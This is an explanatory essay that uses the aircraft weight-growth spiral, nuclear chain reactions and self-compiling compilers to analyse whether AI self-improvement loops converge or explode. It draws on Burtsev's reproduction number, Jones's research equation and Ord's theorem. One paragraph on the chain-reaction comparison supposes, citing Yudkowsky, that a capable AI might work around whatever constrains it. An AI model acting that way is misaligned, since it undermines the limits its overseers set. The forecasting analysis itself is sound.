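Aircraft often gain weight before they fly. An early survey, *Weight Growth of Experimental Jet Fighter Airplanes*, compared the specified combat weights of fighters with their actual weights at first flight, and found negligible growth in some aircraft and serious growth in others. Projects usually began with an estimate that covered every known item. Unforeseen items then set off an "inflationary weight growth spiral", which tapered off as the aircraft neared completion. The tapering is weak evidence that the spiral itself converged, because by that stage engineers also have fewer unforeseen items left to discover and fewer parts they can still resize.

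In *Hypothesis on Weight Growth During the Development Stage of Aircraft*, Herbst (1968) observed weight growth in nearly all known projects and proposed an explanation. Even if engineers estimate the total weight correctly, they will make some parts too light and others too heavy. The parts that are too light cannot withstand the specified loads, so engineers find and strengthen them. The parts that are too heavy can withstand those loads, so engineers may never notice that they could trim them.

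The weight spiral multiplies an early mistake, but correcting the mistake late removes little more than the original error. Suppose an aircraft has a growth factor of 4 and its landing gear is 100 kg too heavy. The designers will make the whole aircraft 400 kg heavier as a result. If they discover the mistake at the end of development, they can take 100 kg off the landing gear, but the other 300 kg remains because they have already sized the other parts.

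Allowing for weight growth in advance creates a different problem, because designers make their estimates accurate by planning for a heavier aircraft. Herbst considered a series of similar aircraft in which each project adds the previous one's weight growth to its starting estimate. After many projects, weight growth approaches zero, but the aircraft end up about twice as overweight as the first one.

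Experience may not have made engineers better at predicting weight. *A Light Look at a Comparison Between Empty Aircraft, Actual and Estimated* (Nagy, 1997) compared estimated and actual empty weights from 1943–1969 with those from 1970–1988. Two statistical tests found no clear difference in accuracy between the periods, though such tests can miss a modest improvement.

### Progress between generations

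The spiral stops once a change has had its full effect. It makes a lighter seat more valuable, but it doesn't help engineers invent the next one. In a 1994 paper listed by SAWE, R. Alan Bird describes the work behind a seat for Cessna's 525 business jet. Cessna wanted a seat structure that weighed no more than 20 pounds, eight pounds less than the manufacturer's typical seat. It also had to withstand much stronger crash forces. The engineers first planned to modify an existing design, but realized within a day that this wouldn't work. They spent more than 2,000 hours on a new design that used composites, high-strength aluminum and honeycomb panels.

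The fuel efficiency of airliners gives a long record of what such new ideas have achieved. *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (Hameed and Rutherford, 2025), written for the research organization International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), estimates the average for aircraft delivered each year since 1960. One of its measures is the fuel needed to carry a tonne of payload one kilometer. The other, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), covers only cruise and adjusts for cabin size, which makes it less sensitive to changes in the mix of aircraft that airlines buy.

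| Period | Annual change in fuel per tonne-kilometer | Annual change in ICAO measure | New aircraft types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | −2.8% | −2.0% | 12 |
| 1970s | +0.4% | −0.2% | 17 |
| 1980s | −2.8% | −1.9% | 35 |
| 1990s | −0.8% | −1.0% | 53 |
| 2000s | −0.6% | −0.5% | 50 |
| 2010s | −2.0% | −1.0% | 40 |
| 2020–24 | +0.4% | −0.4% | 4 |

The gains came in bursts rather than shrinking steadily each decade. Fuel burn fell quickly in the 1980s, when the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A320 entered service, and again in the 2010s with the Boeing 787, Airbus A350 and new engines for older designs. The case for a long-term slowdown is stronger on the ICAO measure, which improved only about half as fast in the 2010s as in the 1980s. The figures for the 1960s are less certain because the fuel model covered only 32 percent of the passenger aircraft delivered in that decade.

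An earlier ICCT analysis, which ended in 2010, found substantial progress in only two of the previous five decades and concluded that the improvements from new aircraft had decreased over time. Anyone who extrapolated that slowdown would not have predicted the gains of the following decade.

Hameed and Rutherford attribute the stall since 2020 mainly to a lack of new aircraft types. Manufacturers introduced only four between 2020 and 2024, compared with 32 between 1995 and 1999. According to the ICCT's press release, they have committed to only one more before 2035, Boeing's 777X. But the number of new types doesn't explain the whole record. Fuel per tonne-kilometer fell by only 0.2 percent a year in the late 1990s, despite the many new types. Part of the reason may be that airlines were buying more regional jets, which burn more fuel per tonne-kilometer. The ICAO measure improved by 1.1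 percent a year over the same period.

Recent designs have also limited the weight spiral. The Boeing 737 MAX, Airbus A320neo and A330neo combine new engines with older fuselages, so their designers could not resize the whole aircraft around the new engines. More demanding requirements can also use up some of the gains. The Airbus A321XLR carries extra fuel and a stronger structure to fly farther, and it beats ICAO's 2028 efficiency standard by 3 percent, compared with 8 percent for the average aircraft delivered in 2024.

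Hameed and Rutherford put the typical reduction in fuel burn at about 15 percent per generation. At that rate, the savings shrink as a share of the first aircraft's fuel burn, from 15 percent to 12.75 and then 10.8. But the distance a tonne of payload can travel on a kilogram of fuel increases by the same 18 percent each generation, which is exponential growth. The 43 percent drop in fuel burn between 1970 and 2024 would then represent about three and a half generations, or one every 15 to 16 years.

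Slower progress per year could mean that good ideas have become harder to find, or that manufacturers are launching fewer aircraft that use them. Hameed and Rutherford cite a 2016 study estimating that fuel burn could fall by up to 2.2 percent a year through 2034 if manufacturers adopted every cost-effective technology. That is about twice the average pace since 1970, so manufacturers had not run out of known improvements when progress stalled.

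## What in AI development corresponds to the weight spiral?

The closest AI counterpart of a saved kilogram is a research improvement that makes the next improvement easier to find. Engineers can calculate how much lighter an aircraft's wing can be when its seats get lighter. A better training method gives an AI company a more capable model, but nobody can calculate in advance what that model will help researchers discover. A 2026 model by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences describes this loop with a ratio that corresponds to the aircraft's feedback ratio. When the ratio is below 1, the model leads to the same formula as the weight spiral.

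### From one improvement to the next

Suppose researchers find a training method that gets the same results from half the compute. Their company will probably keep using as much compute as before, so its next model will be more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of good data or of training compute could make the improvement smaller.

The company then uses the new model for research. Ord gives some early examples. In 2016, researchers used AI to find better optimization algorithms, the procedures that adjust a neural network during training. In 2022, others used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in neural networks. By 2026, AI systems were helping to write the code for new models and running experiments to improve them. A more capable model should do all this better, but it may lack the skills for the parts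 of research that still need people, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Researchers also need compute, both to run the models that help them and to test ideas.

Suppose the new model suggests a hundred changes to the training method. The company must test them, discard the failures, and check that the rest work together in a full-sized model. Only changes that pass these tests can improve the next model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs among the possible limits on long-term growth. It adds that a larger gain in one generation may not make the next one arrive sooner.

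Even a successful improvement may return too little to keep the feedback loop going. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older blog post, gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on production. It invests $5 million in research and cuts those costs by 3 percent, which saves $300,000 a year. The company can put the savings into more research, so it has a feedback loop, but it needs more than 16 years to recover the first investment.

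### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these steps in one equation. Capability, x, depends on the lowest cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 means that the tasks cost about 1 percent less, and a rise of 0.69 means that they cost half as much. Capability increases at the rate

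dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here r is the baseline productivity of research, which rises with funding and staff. The function f(x) falls as capability rises, because the remaining discoveries are harder. The last factor, e^Φ, is the boost from AI's help with research. It depends on how capable AI was a time τ earlier, since new capabilities take time to affect research.

Three quantities determine what happens to a small extra gain:

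- The recursive gain, a, measures how much extra capability would speed up research if nothing got in the way. If a is 1.2, making the tasks 1 percent cheaper would speed up research by 1.2 percent.
- The transmitted fraction, χ, is the share of that potential boost that makes it through the development pipeline. It lies between 0 and 1.
- The hardening rate, σ, measures how quickly progress gets harder. If σ is 1, making the tasks 1 percent cheaper also makes further progress 1 percent slower.

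χ can be high even when people do much of the work, as long as they evaluate and adopt the AI's contributions quickly. A fully automated laboratory would have a low χ if most of its output failed testing. The share of research work that AI completes at Anthropic, for example, is therefore not an estimate of χ.

Now suppose a lucky discovery puts capability slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Let ξ be this lead and v the current pace of progress. The lead brings researchers to harder problems sooner, which slows progress by vσξ. After the delay τ, it also makes their research more productive, which speeds progress up by vχaξ. The lead therefore changes at the rate

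dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

Without feedback, only the first term would matter, and the lead would shrink by a fraction vσ each year. Added up over time, a lead that starts at 1 would then amount to 1/(vσ), where a lead of 1 that lasts a year counts as 1. For as long as it lasts, each unit of lead generates new gains at a rate of vχa a year. The total gain that it passes on is

R = vχa/(vσ) = χa/σ

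Burtsev calls R the recursive reproduction number. It works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each infected person infects. The lead grows if R is above 1, because a small gain then more than replaces itself, and fades if R is below 1.

With a = 1.2, χ = 0.5 and σ = 1, R is 0.6. A first gain of 1 percent later produces further gains of 0.6 percent, which produce 0.36 percent, then 0.22 percent, and so on. The total is

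1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 2.5

This is the aircraft's growth factor with R in place of q. Burtsev finds the threshold by analyzing the stability of the equation and doesn't add up the rounds, but the equation itself confirms the sum. Let T be the lead added up over all future time. A lead that starts at ξ₀ and fades to zero changes by −ξ₀ overall, so integrating both sides gives −ξ₀ = −vσ(1 − R)T. Hence

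T = (ξ₀/vσ) × 1/(1 − R)

The first factor is the total without feedback, and the second is the multiplier.

The pace v cancels out of R because faster research brings both the benefits and the harder problems sooner. More money or staff can therefore speed up AI progress without moving the loop closer to the threshold, just as extra engineers could finish an aircraft design sooner without changing its growth factor. So rapid progress alone does not show that R is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold from elasticities.

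The delay also cancels out of R, but it limits how quickly a lead can grow. However fast research becomes, a lead can grow by at most a factor of R in each delay period. With R = 1.5 and a half-year delay, for example, it could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Just above the threshold, growth would be so slow that it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary acceleration.

### A lead that fades while progress continues

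An aircraft's growth factor multiplies the size of a weight change. If an airliner has a growth factor of 4, removing a kilogram leaves the finished design 4 kg lighter for good. In Burtsev's model, the multiplier 1/(1 − R) applies to how long a lead lasts. If the delay is short, a lead of 1 percent with R = 0.6 lasts about 2.5 times as long as it would without feedback. The lead never reaches 2.5 percent, because earlier gains are already fading when later ones arrive.

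In Burtsev's simulations, 0 is today's capability and 1 is the limit of the current research approach. Two companies start at 0 and follow his equation with the feedback switched off. If a discovery suddenly takes one of them to 0.1 at the start, that company reaches 0.526 after 24 years and the other reaches 0.5. The lead shrinks by almost three-quarters, while both companies make far more progress than the discovery provided.

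The company with the discovery stays 2.7 years ahead of its rival, but 2.7 years of progress adds less capability as discoveries get harder. Damping in this model therefore means the capability gap closes. Progress continues because the companies are still doing research that doesn't depend on the original gain. The aircraft spiral has no such background progress, so the design stops changing when the rounds die out.

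### Weak feedback over many decades

Weak feedback can still save a lot of time. Burtsev simulated a "smooth scaling" scenario in which R never rises above about 0.18. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a set of important tasks, at 0.5 on the capability scale, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tests, at 0.8. Without feedback, capability reaches AGI after 24 years and ASI after 96. With feedback, it reaches them after about 21 and 74 years, so ASI arrives about 22 years earlier.

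With an R of 0.18, feedback multiplies the effect of a single small gain by only about 1.2. But AI's help accumulates as capability rises. In the equation, research is about 24 percent faster at the AGI threshold than it would be at the same capability without feedback, and about 44 percent faster at the ASI threshold. Going from AGI to ASI would take 72 years without feedback because the remaining discoveries are so hard. Feedback shortens that period by 19 years, compared with less than three years saved on the way to AGI.

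The thresholds and other parameters are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. For example, moving the ASI threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the saving from 22 years to about 10. Burtsev also assumed a feedback delay of half a year and chose the baseline speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback. That date is based on two expert surveys, one of them from 2023, before AI did much of the research work at AI companies. Burtsev presents the scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts, and says no direct empirical estimates yet constrain the recursive gain or the shape of the hardening curve.

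A stronger loop brings the thresholds much closer. When Burtsev raised the recursive gain from 0.5 to 3, R peaked at only about 1.06 before falling again as capability approached the assumed limit. Yet capability reached the ASI threshold after 25 years instead of 74. R was above 1 for only a small part of that time, so most of the speedup came from stronger feedback along the whole path. A loop whose R stays just below 1 could therefore change the timing almost as much as one whose R briefly exceeds 1.

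### Four feedback loops compared

Writers have also compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction and to a compiler that compiles itself. A compiler is a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run.

| | Aircraft weight spiral | AI research loop | Nuclear chain reaction | Self-compiling compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Take-off mass | Research capability | Number of neutrons | Speed of the compiler |
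| What stays fixed? | Payload and range | Staff and computing hardware, when testing whether the loop sustains itself | Layout of the uranium and control rods | Source code |
| Do the rounds take time? | No, they are steps in a calculation | Yes, probably months | Yes, usually a tiny fraction of a second | Yes, the time needed to compile the program |
| Does each round need a new discovery? | No | Usually | No | No |
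| Can the ratio change? | Yes, with range, technology or frozen parts | Yes, as models and research problems change | Yes, when operators move the rods | It drops to zero after the first gain |
| Is there a natural floor or ceiling? | Mass cannot fall below the payload | Physical limits exist, but nobody knows where progress would stop | The supply of uranium | The fastest version that the source code allows |

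The need for discoveries separates AI from the other three. Once an engineer has made a seat lighter, the smaller wing follows from known physics. A more capable AI model makes it easier to look for another improvement, but researchers or the model still have to find one. This resembles progress between generations of airliners, where each saving of roughly 15 percent in fuel burn depended on new engines, wings or materials. Burtsev's hardening rate σ describes how the search for AI improvements gets harder, and the weight spiral has no equivalent.

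The AI loop also has no fixed requirements like an aircraft's payload and range. Airlines specify these, so engineers can turn a weight saving into a smaller aircraft. An AI company that halves the compute needed for a given capability usually uses the saving to train a better model, and may also buy more hardware and hire more researchers. Measuring the loop then requires separating the effect of AI's help from the effect of the extra hardware and researchers.

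### The nuclear chain reaction

The mathematics of a chain reaction below its threshold is identical to that of the weight spiral. In a pile of uranium, some atoms split without any outside trigger and release neutrons. Suppose they supply S neutrons per generation, and each neutron leads to k more in the next. Once the total number n has settled, it must satisfy

n = S + kn

so n = S/(1 − k). This is Ballhaus's equation for gross weight, with the spontaneous neutrons in place of the fixed weight and kn in place of the variable weight. At k = 0.9, the pile contains ten times as many neutrons as the uranium supplies in each generation, and at k = 0.99, a hundred times as many. This is why the neutron level rose and then leveled off whenever Fermi's team pulled the rod out a little further in Chicago.

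The chain reaction has two advantages over the aircraft as a model for AI. Its rounds happen one after another in real time, and the same pile can operate below or above the threshold. An aircraft design with a feedback ratio above 1 has no solution, so no one can build it.

Fermi's pile also shows why the speed of each part of a loop matters. Yudkowsky notes that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, as the fragments of split atoms break down further. After the last pull of the rod, the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, gave a k of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. The delayed neutrons raised k to 1.0006. Because the reaction depended on them to grow, it took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

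AI also has fast feedback, through software, and slow feedback, through chips. Yudkowsky uses "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. If the loop needs those factories to pass the threshold, it would accelerate much more slowly than if software alone were enough. A single estimate of the loop's total strength could hide this difference.

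However, splitting one uranium atom doesn't make the next one harder to split, so the pile has no equivalent of σ until it has used up a significant part of its fuel. Growth above the threshold also differs, although the thresholds themselves look alike. With a constant k above 1, the number of neutrons doubles at regular intervals. In Burtsev's model, if R stays above 1 and outside inputs stay fixed, the time needed to halve the cost of research tasks keeps getting shorter.

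Yudkowsky gives another reason to be cautious about the comparison. When someone pushes a control rod into a pile, the uranium bricks "will not try to shove the rod back out", but a capable AI might look for a way around whatever was holding it back. If it had too little compute to test its ideas, for example, it could search for tests that need less, and finding them would raise χ. People at AI companies already have good reason to do the same. Such workarounds raise R while harder discoveries lower it, and we can't tell from the physics of uranium which effect will be larger.

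### The compiler that compiles itself

In a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers as an example of self-improvement that has a limit. Suppose programmers write the source code for a new compiler that is good at making other programs run faster. They first translate it with their old compiler, which does a poor job, so the new compiler itself runs slowly. They then run the new compiler on its own source code and get a compiler that produces fast programs and also runs fast. If they repeat the process, they get the same compiler again, because neither the source code nor the method of translating it has changed.

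Some of AI's contributions to research probably work like this. A faster way to multiply matrices lets every later training run use less compute, but doesn't help anyone find an even faster way. AI assistance with routine tasks can also reach a limit. If writing code takes up 30 percent of the time in a research project, an AI that did it instantly would make the project about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). A better AI programmer would speed the project up further only if it could also help with the other 70 percent.

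Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion about compilers in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he compared using a compiler to buying a single bond. If someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest, their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If they instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent interest and reinvested 80 percent of the interest, their holdings would grow by 4 percent a year, and the growth would continue because the reinvested interest would itself earn interest.

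The compiler is an imperfect model for AI because its speed has no effect on the quality of its output. The fast version makes the same improvements to a program as the slow version, because programmers wrote those improvements into the compiler's source code. A more capable AI model can suggest changes that its predecessor would have missed, including changes to the code and data that will train its successor. This removes the reason the compiler must stop after one gain, but it doesn't guarantee that each new version will be better at finding the next improvement.

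In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed telling a strong loop from a weak one by adding a gain from outside and seeing how much faster further gains arrive. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, without revealing how they worked. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would fall only from about 18 months to 17, because computer speed was not what limited the engineers. If the engineers were instead software running on the chips they designed, he argued, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. One commenter disputed the guess about Intel, arguing that designing new chips requires simulations that older computers could not run.

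Burtsev's small lead ξ expresses Yudkowsky's experiment mathematically. An AI company could run part of it by giving some research teams its latest model and others last year's, then comparing how much each group improves the next model. The result would help estimate χa, the boost that reaches the successor. To work out R, the company would also need to know how much harder the next improvement had become.

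## Do shrinking gains imply a finite total?

Gains can shrink in every round and their total can still grow without limit, as in Ord's series of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The average airliner's savings of 1 kg, 0.76 kg, 0.58 kg and so on shrink more slowly at first, but they add up to only 4.2 kg.

| Rounds | Total of 1 + 0.76 + 0.58 + … | Total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.12 | 2.28 |
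| 10 | 3.92 | 2.93 |
| 37 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 100 | 4.20 | 5.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.20 | 14.39 |

Grouping the gains shows why the second total has no limit. The gains 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, because 1/3 is more than 1/4. The next four gains, from 1/5 to 1/8, also add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next eight and the next sixteen. There is always another group that adds more than 1/2, so the total eventually passes any number.

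The airliner's total has a limit, but it stays ahead of the second series' total for 36 rounds. The airliner's feedback ratio remains at 0.76, while the ratio in the second series climbs toward 1. A ratio that climbs toward 1 doesn't guarantee an unlimited total. The gains 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have such a ratio, but they add up to only about 1.64. Shrinking gains from AI research could therefore have a finite or an unlimited total, depending on how they shrink over the long run. The equation that economists most often use for research makes a specific assumption about this.

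### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how research improves technology in general. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labor. Efficiency then improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers add the same amount of efficiency every year. If β is 2, they add half as much per year once efficiency has doubled. Ord uses economists' names for these effects, "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

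Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of discoveries that AI researchers have already made and can't make again. They have removed duplicate text from web training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

With a fixed research staff, the equation has a simple solution:

A^β = A₀^β + βδL^λ × t

where A₀ is efficiency at the start and t is the time since then. The right-hand side rises by the same amount every year, so A has no ceiling however large β is. Progress can still become very slow. If β is 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 3 years, the next takes 12 and the one after that 48.

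Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the growing number of people doing research. AI could change this by supplying the research labor itself. Suppose that AI systems do all the research. If C is the computing hardware that runs them, doubling their efficiency lets the same hardware do twice as much research, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

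Better algorithms now speed up progress by adding labor, through λ, and slow it by using up ideas, through β. With fixed hardware, the percentage growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same condition Chan and colleagues use.

This model represents an increase in AI labor, not in AI intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Tadepalli rejects as implausible the model's implication that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If some research tasks need abilities that current systems lack, running more copies won't get those tasks done. The lower bound therefore holds only if AI can already do every part of the research.

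### Growth with no ceiling

Ord combines the exponents into a single number, r = 1 + λ − β, and the constants into k:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The value of r determines the shape of growth when outside inputs stay fixed.

| r | Growth of A over time | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Slower than a straight line | Falls |
| 0 | A straight line | Falls |
| Between 0 and 1 | Faster than a straight line, slower than an exponential | Falls |
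| 1 | Exponential | Stays constant |
| Above 1 | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a fixed date | Rises |

None of these cases has a ceiling. Suppose r = 0.5, and efficiency starts at 1 and grows at 20 percent a year.

| Year | Efficiency | Rate of gain per year | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 30 | 16 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 90 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 990 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

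The percentage growth rate after t years is 2/(10 + t), which gives 2/10, 2/11, 2/12 and so on. These terms shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total is also unlimited. The same is true for every r below 1, because the growth rate after many years is close to 1/(1 − r) divided by the number of years. Jones's equation can therefore represent severe diminishing returns, but it can't produce a loop that settles at a finite level, as the weight spiral does.

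The total is finite only if there is some level at which progress stops. A small step up in efficiency takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the rate of progress. If that rate is above zero at every level, each level takes a finite time to reach, and efficiency eventually passes all of them. The aircraft's total has a fixed end point, and each round closes 24 percent of the remaining distance to it. An AI loop would behave similarly if each round closed a constant share of the distance to some maximum, set perhaps by physics or by a shortage of data.

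Growth without a ceiling can still be too slow to matter. In one of Ord's examples, the rate of progress at level A is e^(−A), so it falls exponentially as A rises. Starting from 0 and counting in years, A reaches 10 after about 22,000 years and 20 after about 485 million. Milder diminishing returns can rule out an explosion and still allow a very large total. In Princeton CITP's chess comparison, a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, so its intelligence grows roughly as T log T over a time T.

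### Two different numbers called r

Ord's r is an exponent, but Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in work on the same question, use r for a ratio, which is λ/β in this simple model. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both versions of r have a threshold at 1 and reach it when λ equals β, but they can differ a lot otherwise.

| λ | β | Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | Davidson's ratio, λ/β |
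|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The two are related by

exponent = 1 + β × (ratio − 1)

A reader who mistook a ratio of 2 for an exponent would expect growth to accelerate far more than the model predicts. Each time efficiency doubles, the percentage growth rate rises by 19 percent with an exponent of 1.25, whereas the growth rate would double with an exponent of 2.

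Burtsev's reproduction number belongs with the ratios because it is the boost from AI's help divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. Tadepalli's full model has two ratios, one for efficiency and one for the range of research tasks that AI can do. Whether growth accelerates depends on the smaller ratio.

### Feedback multiplies the growth rate

In practice, outside inputs grow as AI companies add researchers and chips, and the aircraft formula applies again in a new role. The result below follows in a few steps from Cunningham and colleagues' equations, though they don't state it.

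Let g be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and h the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, computing hardware and AI's contribution. In Jones's equation, growing effort pushes g up and harder ideas push it down. It holds steady when the two balance, which requires λh = βg, or

g = (λ/β) × h

Cunningham and colleagues call the factor λ/β the return to research. Now split the growth in research effort into two parts. Outside inputs contribute x percent a year, including the effect of using more compute to train better models. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, which adds to research effort. If 1 percent more efficiency leads to m percent more effort by this route, then

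h = x + mg

Substituting this into the previous equation gives

g = (λ/β)x + (λ/β)mg

The first term on the right is the growth rate without feedback, g₀. In the second, (λ/β)m is the loop strength, s: the return to research multiplied by the elasticities that lead from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to more research effort. So g = g₀ + sg, and

g = g₀/(1 − s)

This is Ballhaus's growth factor with s in place of q. It requires constant elasticities and a loop strength, s, below 1. Suppose outside inputs alone would make efficiency grow by 10 percent a year and s is 0.76. The more efficient AI adds 7.6 percentage points to the growth rate, that improvement adds another 5.8, and so on, until growth settles at about 42 percent a year.

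Feedback weak enough to converge can still greatly speed up progress. The airliner's weight changes once, by 4.2 times the original kilogram, while the AI loop multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 4.2 for as long as outside inputs keep growing. With continuous compounding over ten years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.7 at 10 percent a year and by a factor of about 67 at 42 percent.

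A permanent, one-time increase in outside inputs is a closer match for the saved kilogram. If λ equals β and s is 0.76, a company whose people and hardware always provide 1 percent more research effort than planned will eventually be 4.2 percent more efficient than it would otherwise have been. That lead lasts because the extra effort continues, whereas in Burtsev's model a lead from a single lucky discovery fades.

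A stronger loop takes time to have its full effect. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5 and s jumps from 0 to 0.76 in the example above. Annual growth rises from 10 percent to only about 14 percent after ten years and 19 percent after twenty. The adjustment would be quicker if outside inputs grew faster. Throughout that period, progress accelerates even though the loop is below its threshold, so acceleration doesn't prove that AI could keep accelerating without more people and hardware. If outside inputs stopped growing, the growth rate would gradually fall toward zero, although efficiency would still rise without limit.

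### How a finite sum can produce an explosion

When r is above 1, the equation reaches infinity at a fixed date. The reason is easiest to see in an example that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the engineering. The first doubling takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

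2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This is a geometric series with a ratio of 0.5, and it converges for the same reason as the weight spiral. A loop levels off when its gains form a converging series, but the terms here are the times that successive doublings take. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the computers in the model become infinitely fast.

The ratio can even be the same as the average airliner's. In one calculation, Chan and colleagues set λ − β at 0.39 and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. Nine doublings, enough to raise the growth rate more than tenfold, take about 17 months. If the pattern could continue forever, all the remaining doublings would add less than two months, for a total of 4.5 × 4.2, or about 19 months.

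Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more detailed model. Computing power per dollar initially doubled every four years, and the pace of progress was proportional to the combined number of human and artificial computer scientists, so the doubling time fell to two years once the artificial community was as large as the human one. If people initially spent enough each year to buy machines equal to a tenth of the human community, the model reached infinity in about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, it took just over 21 years, about twice as long.

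Solomonoff didn't expect a literal infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped working. But he thought research capacity could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. His equations leave out both of Jones's obstacles, which is their weak point. Ord notes that real progress in chips has needed more and more labor and capital, and that a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture.

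### Ord's theorem

A new AI model has to exist before it can help to build the next one, so its improvements arrive in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. His theorem, from August 2026, says that capability reaches infinity by a fixed date, which he calls singular growth, if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum.
- The gains have an infinite sum.

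If the times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a limit even after infinitely many generations. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, all the generations finish before some fixed date, and capability passes every level before then.

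| | Times have a finite sum | Times have an infinite sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains have a finite sum** | Capability reaches a limit by a fixed date | Capability approaches a limit but may never reach it |
| **Gains have an infinite sum** | Capability goes to infinity by a fixed date | Capability passes every level, but is finite at every date |

Chalmers discusses a case that fits the top left cell, in which speed keeps doubling but the gains in intelligence diminish. He argues that a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. In his series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, the machines would end up only about a fifth more intelligent. With Solomonoff's shrinking times, they would reach that level within four years.

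A loop that fails one condition doesn't produce a singularity, however easily it meets the other. Ord imagines a loop whose generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, while each generation multiplies capability by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the times have an infinite sum, so there is no singularity. In a second loop, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. These times shrink just fast enough to have a finite sum, about 101 years, and capability goes to infinity by then.

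The roboticist Hans Moravec found a similar dividing line in Solomonoff's example. If the nth generation of computers is n times as fast as the first, successive generations take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and the total grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, they take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years.

Continuous equations hide the role of generation time. Suppose that capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds A² when it finishes, capability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years, and it remains finite however long the process runs.

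The doubling time in this example still shrinks toward zero. By the fifth year, capability is doubling about every 34 days on average, because each generation contains many doublings. A falling doubling time means that growth is faster than exponential, but capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls too. The 19-month limit that follows from Chan and colleagues' figures would disappear if each generation took at least a fixed amount of time. Their calculation stops at nine doublings, so it doesn't depend on capability reaching infinity.

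### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Developing better methods for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold would probably run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

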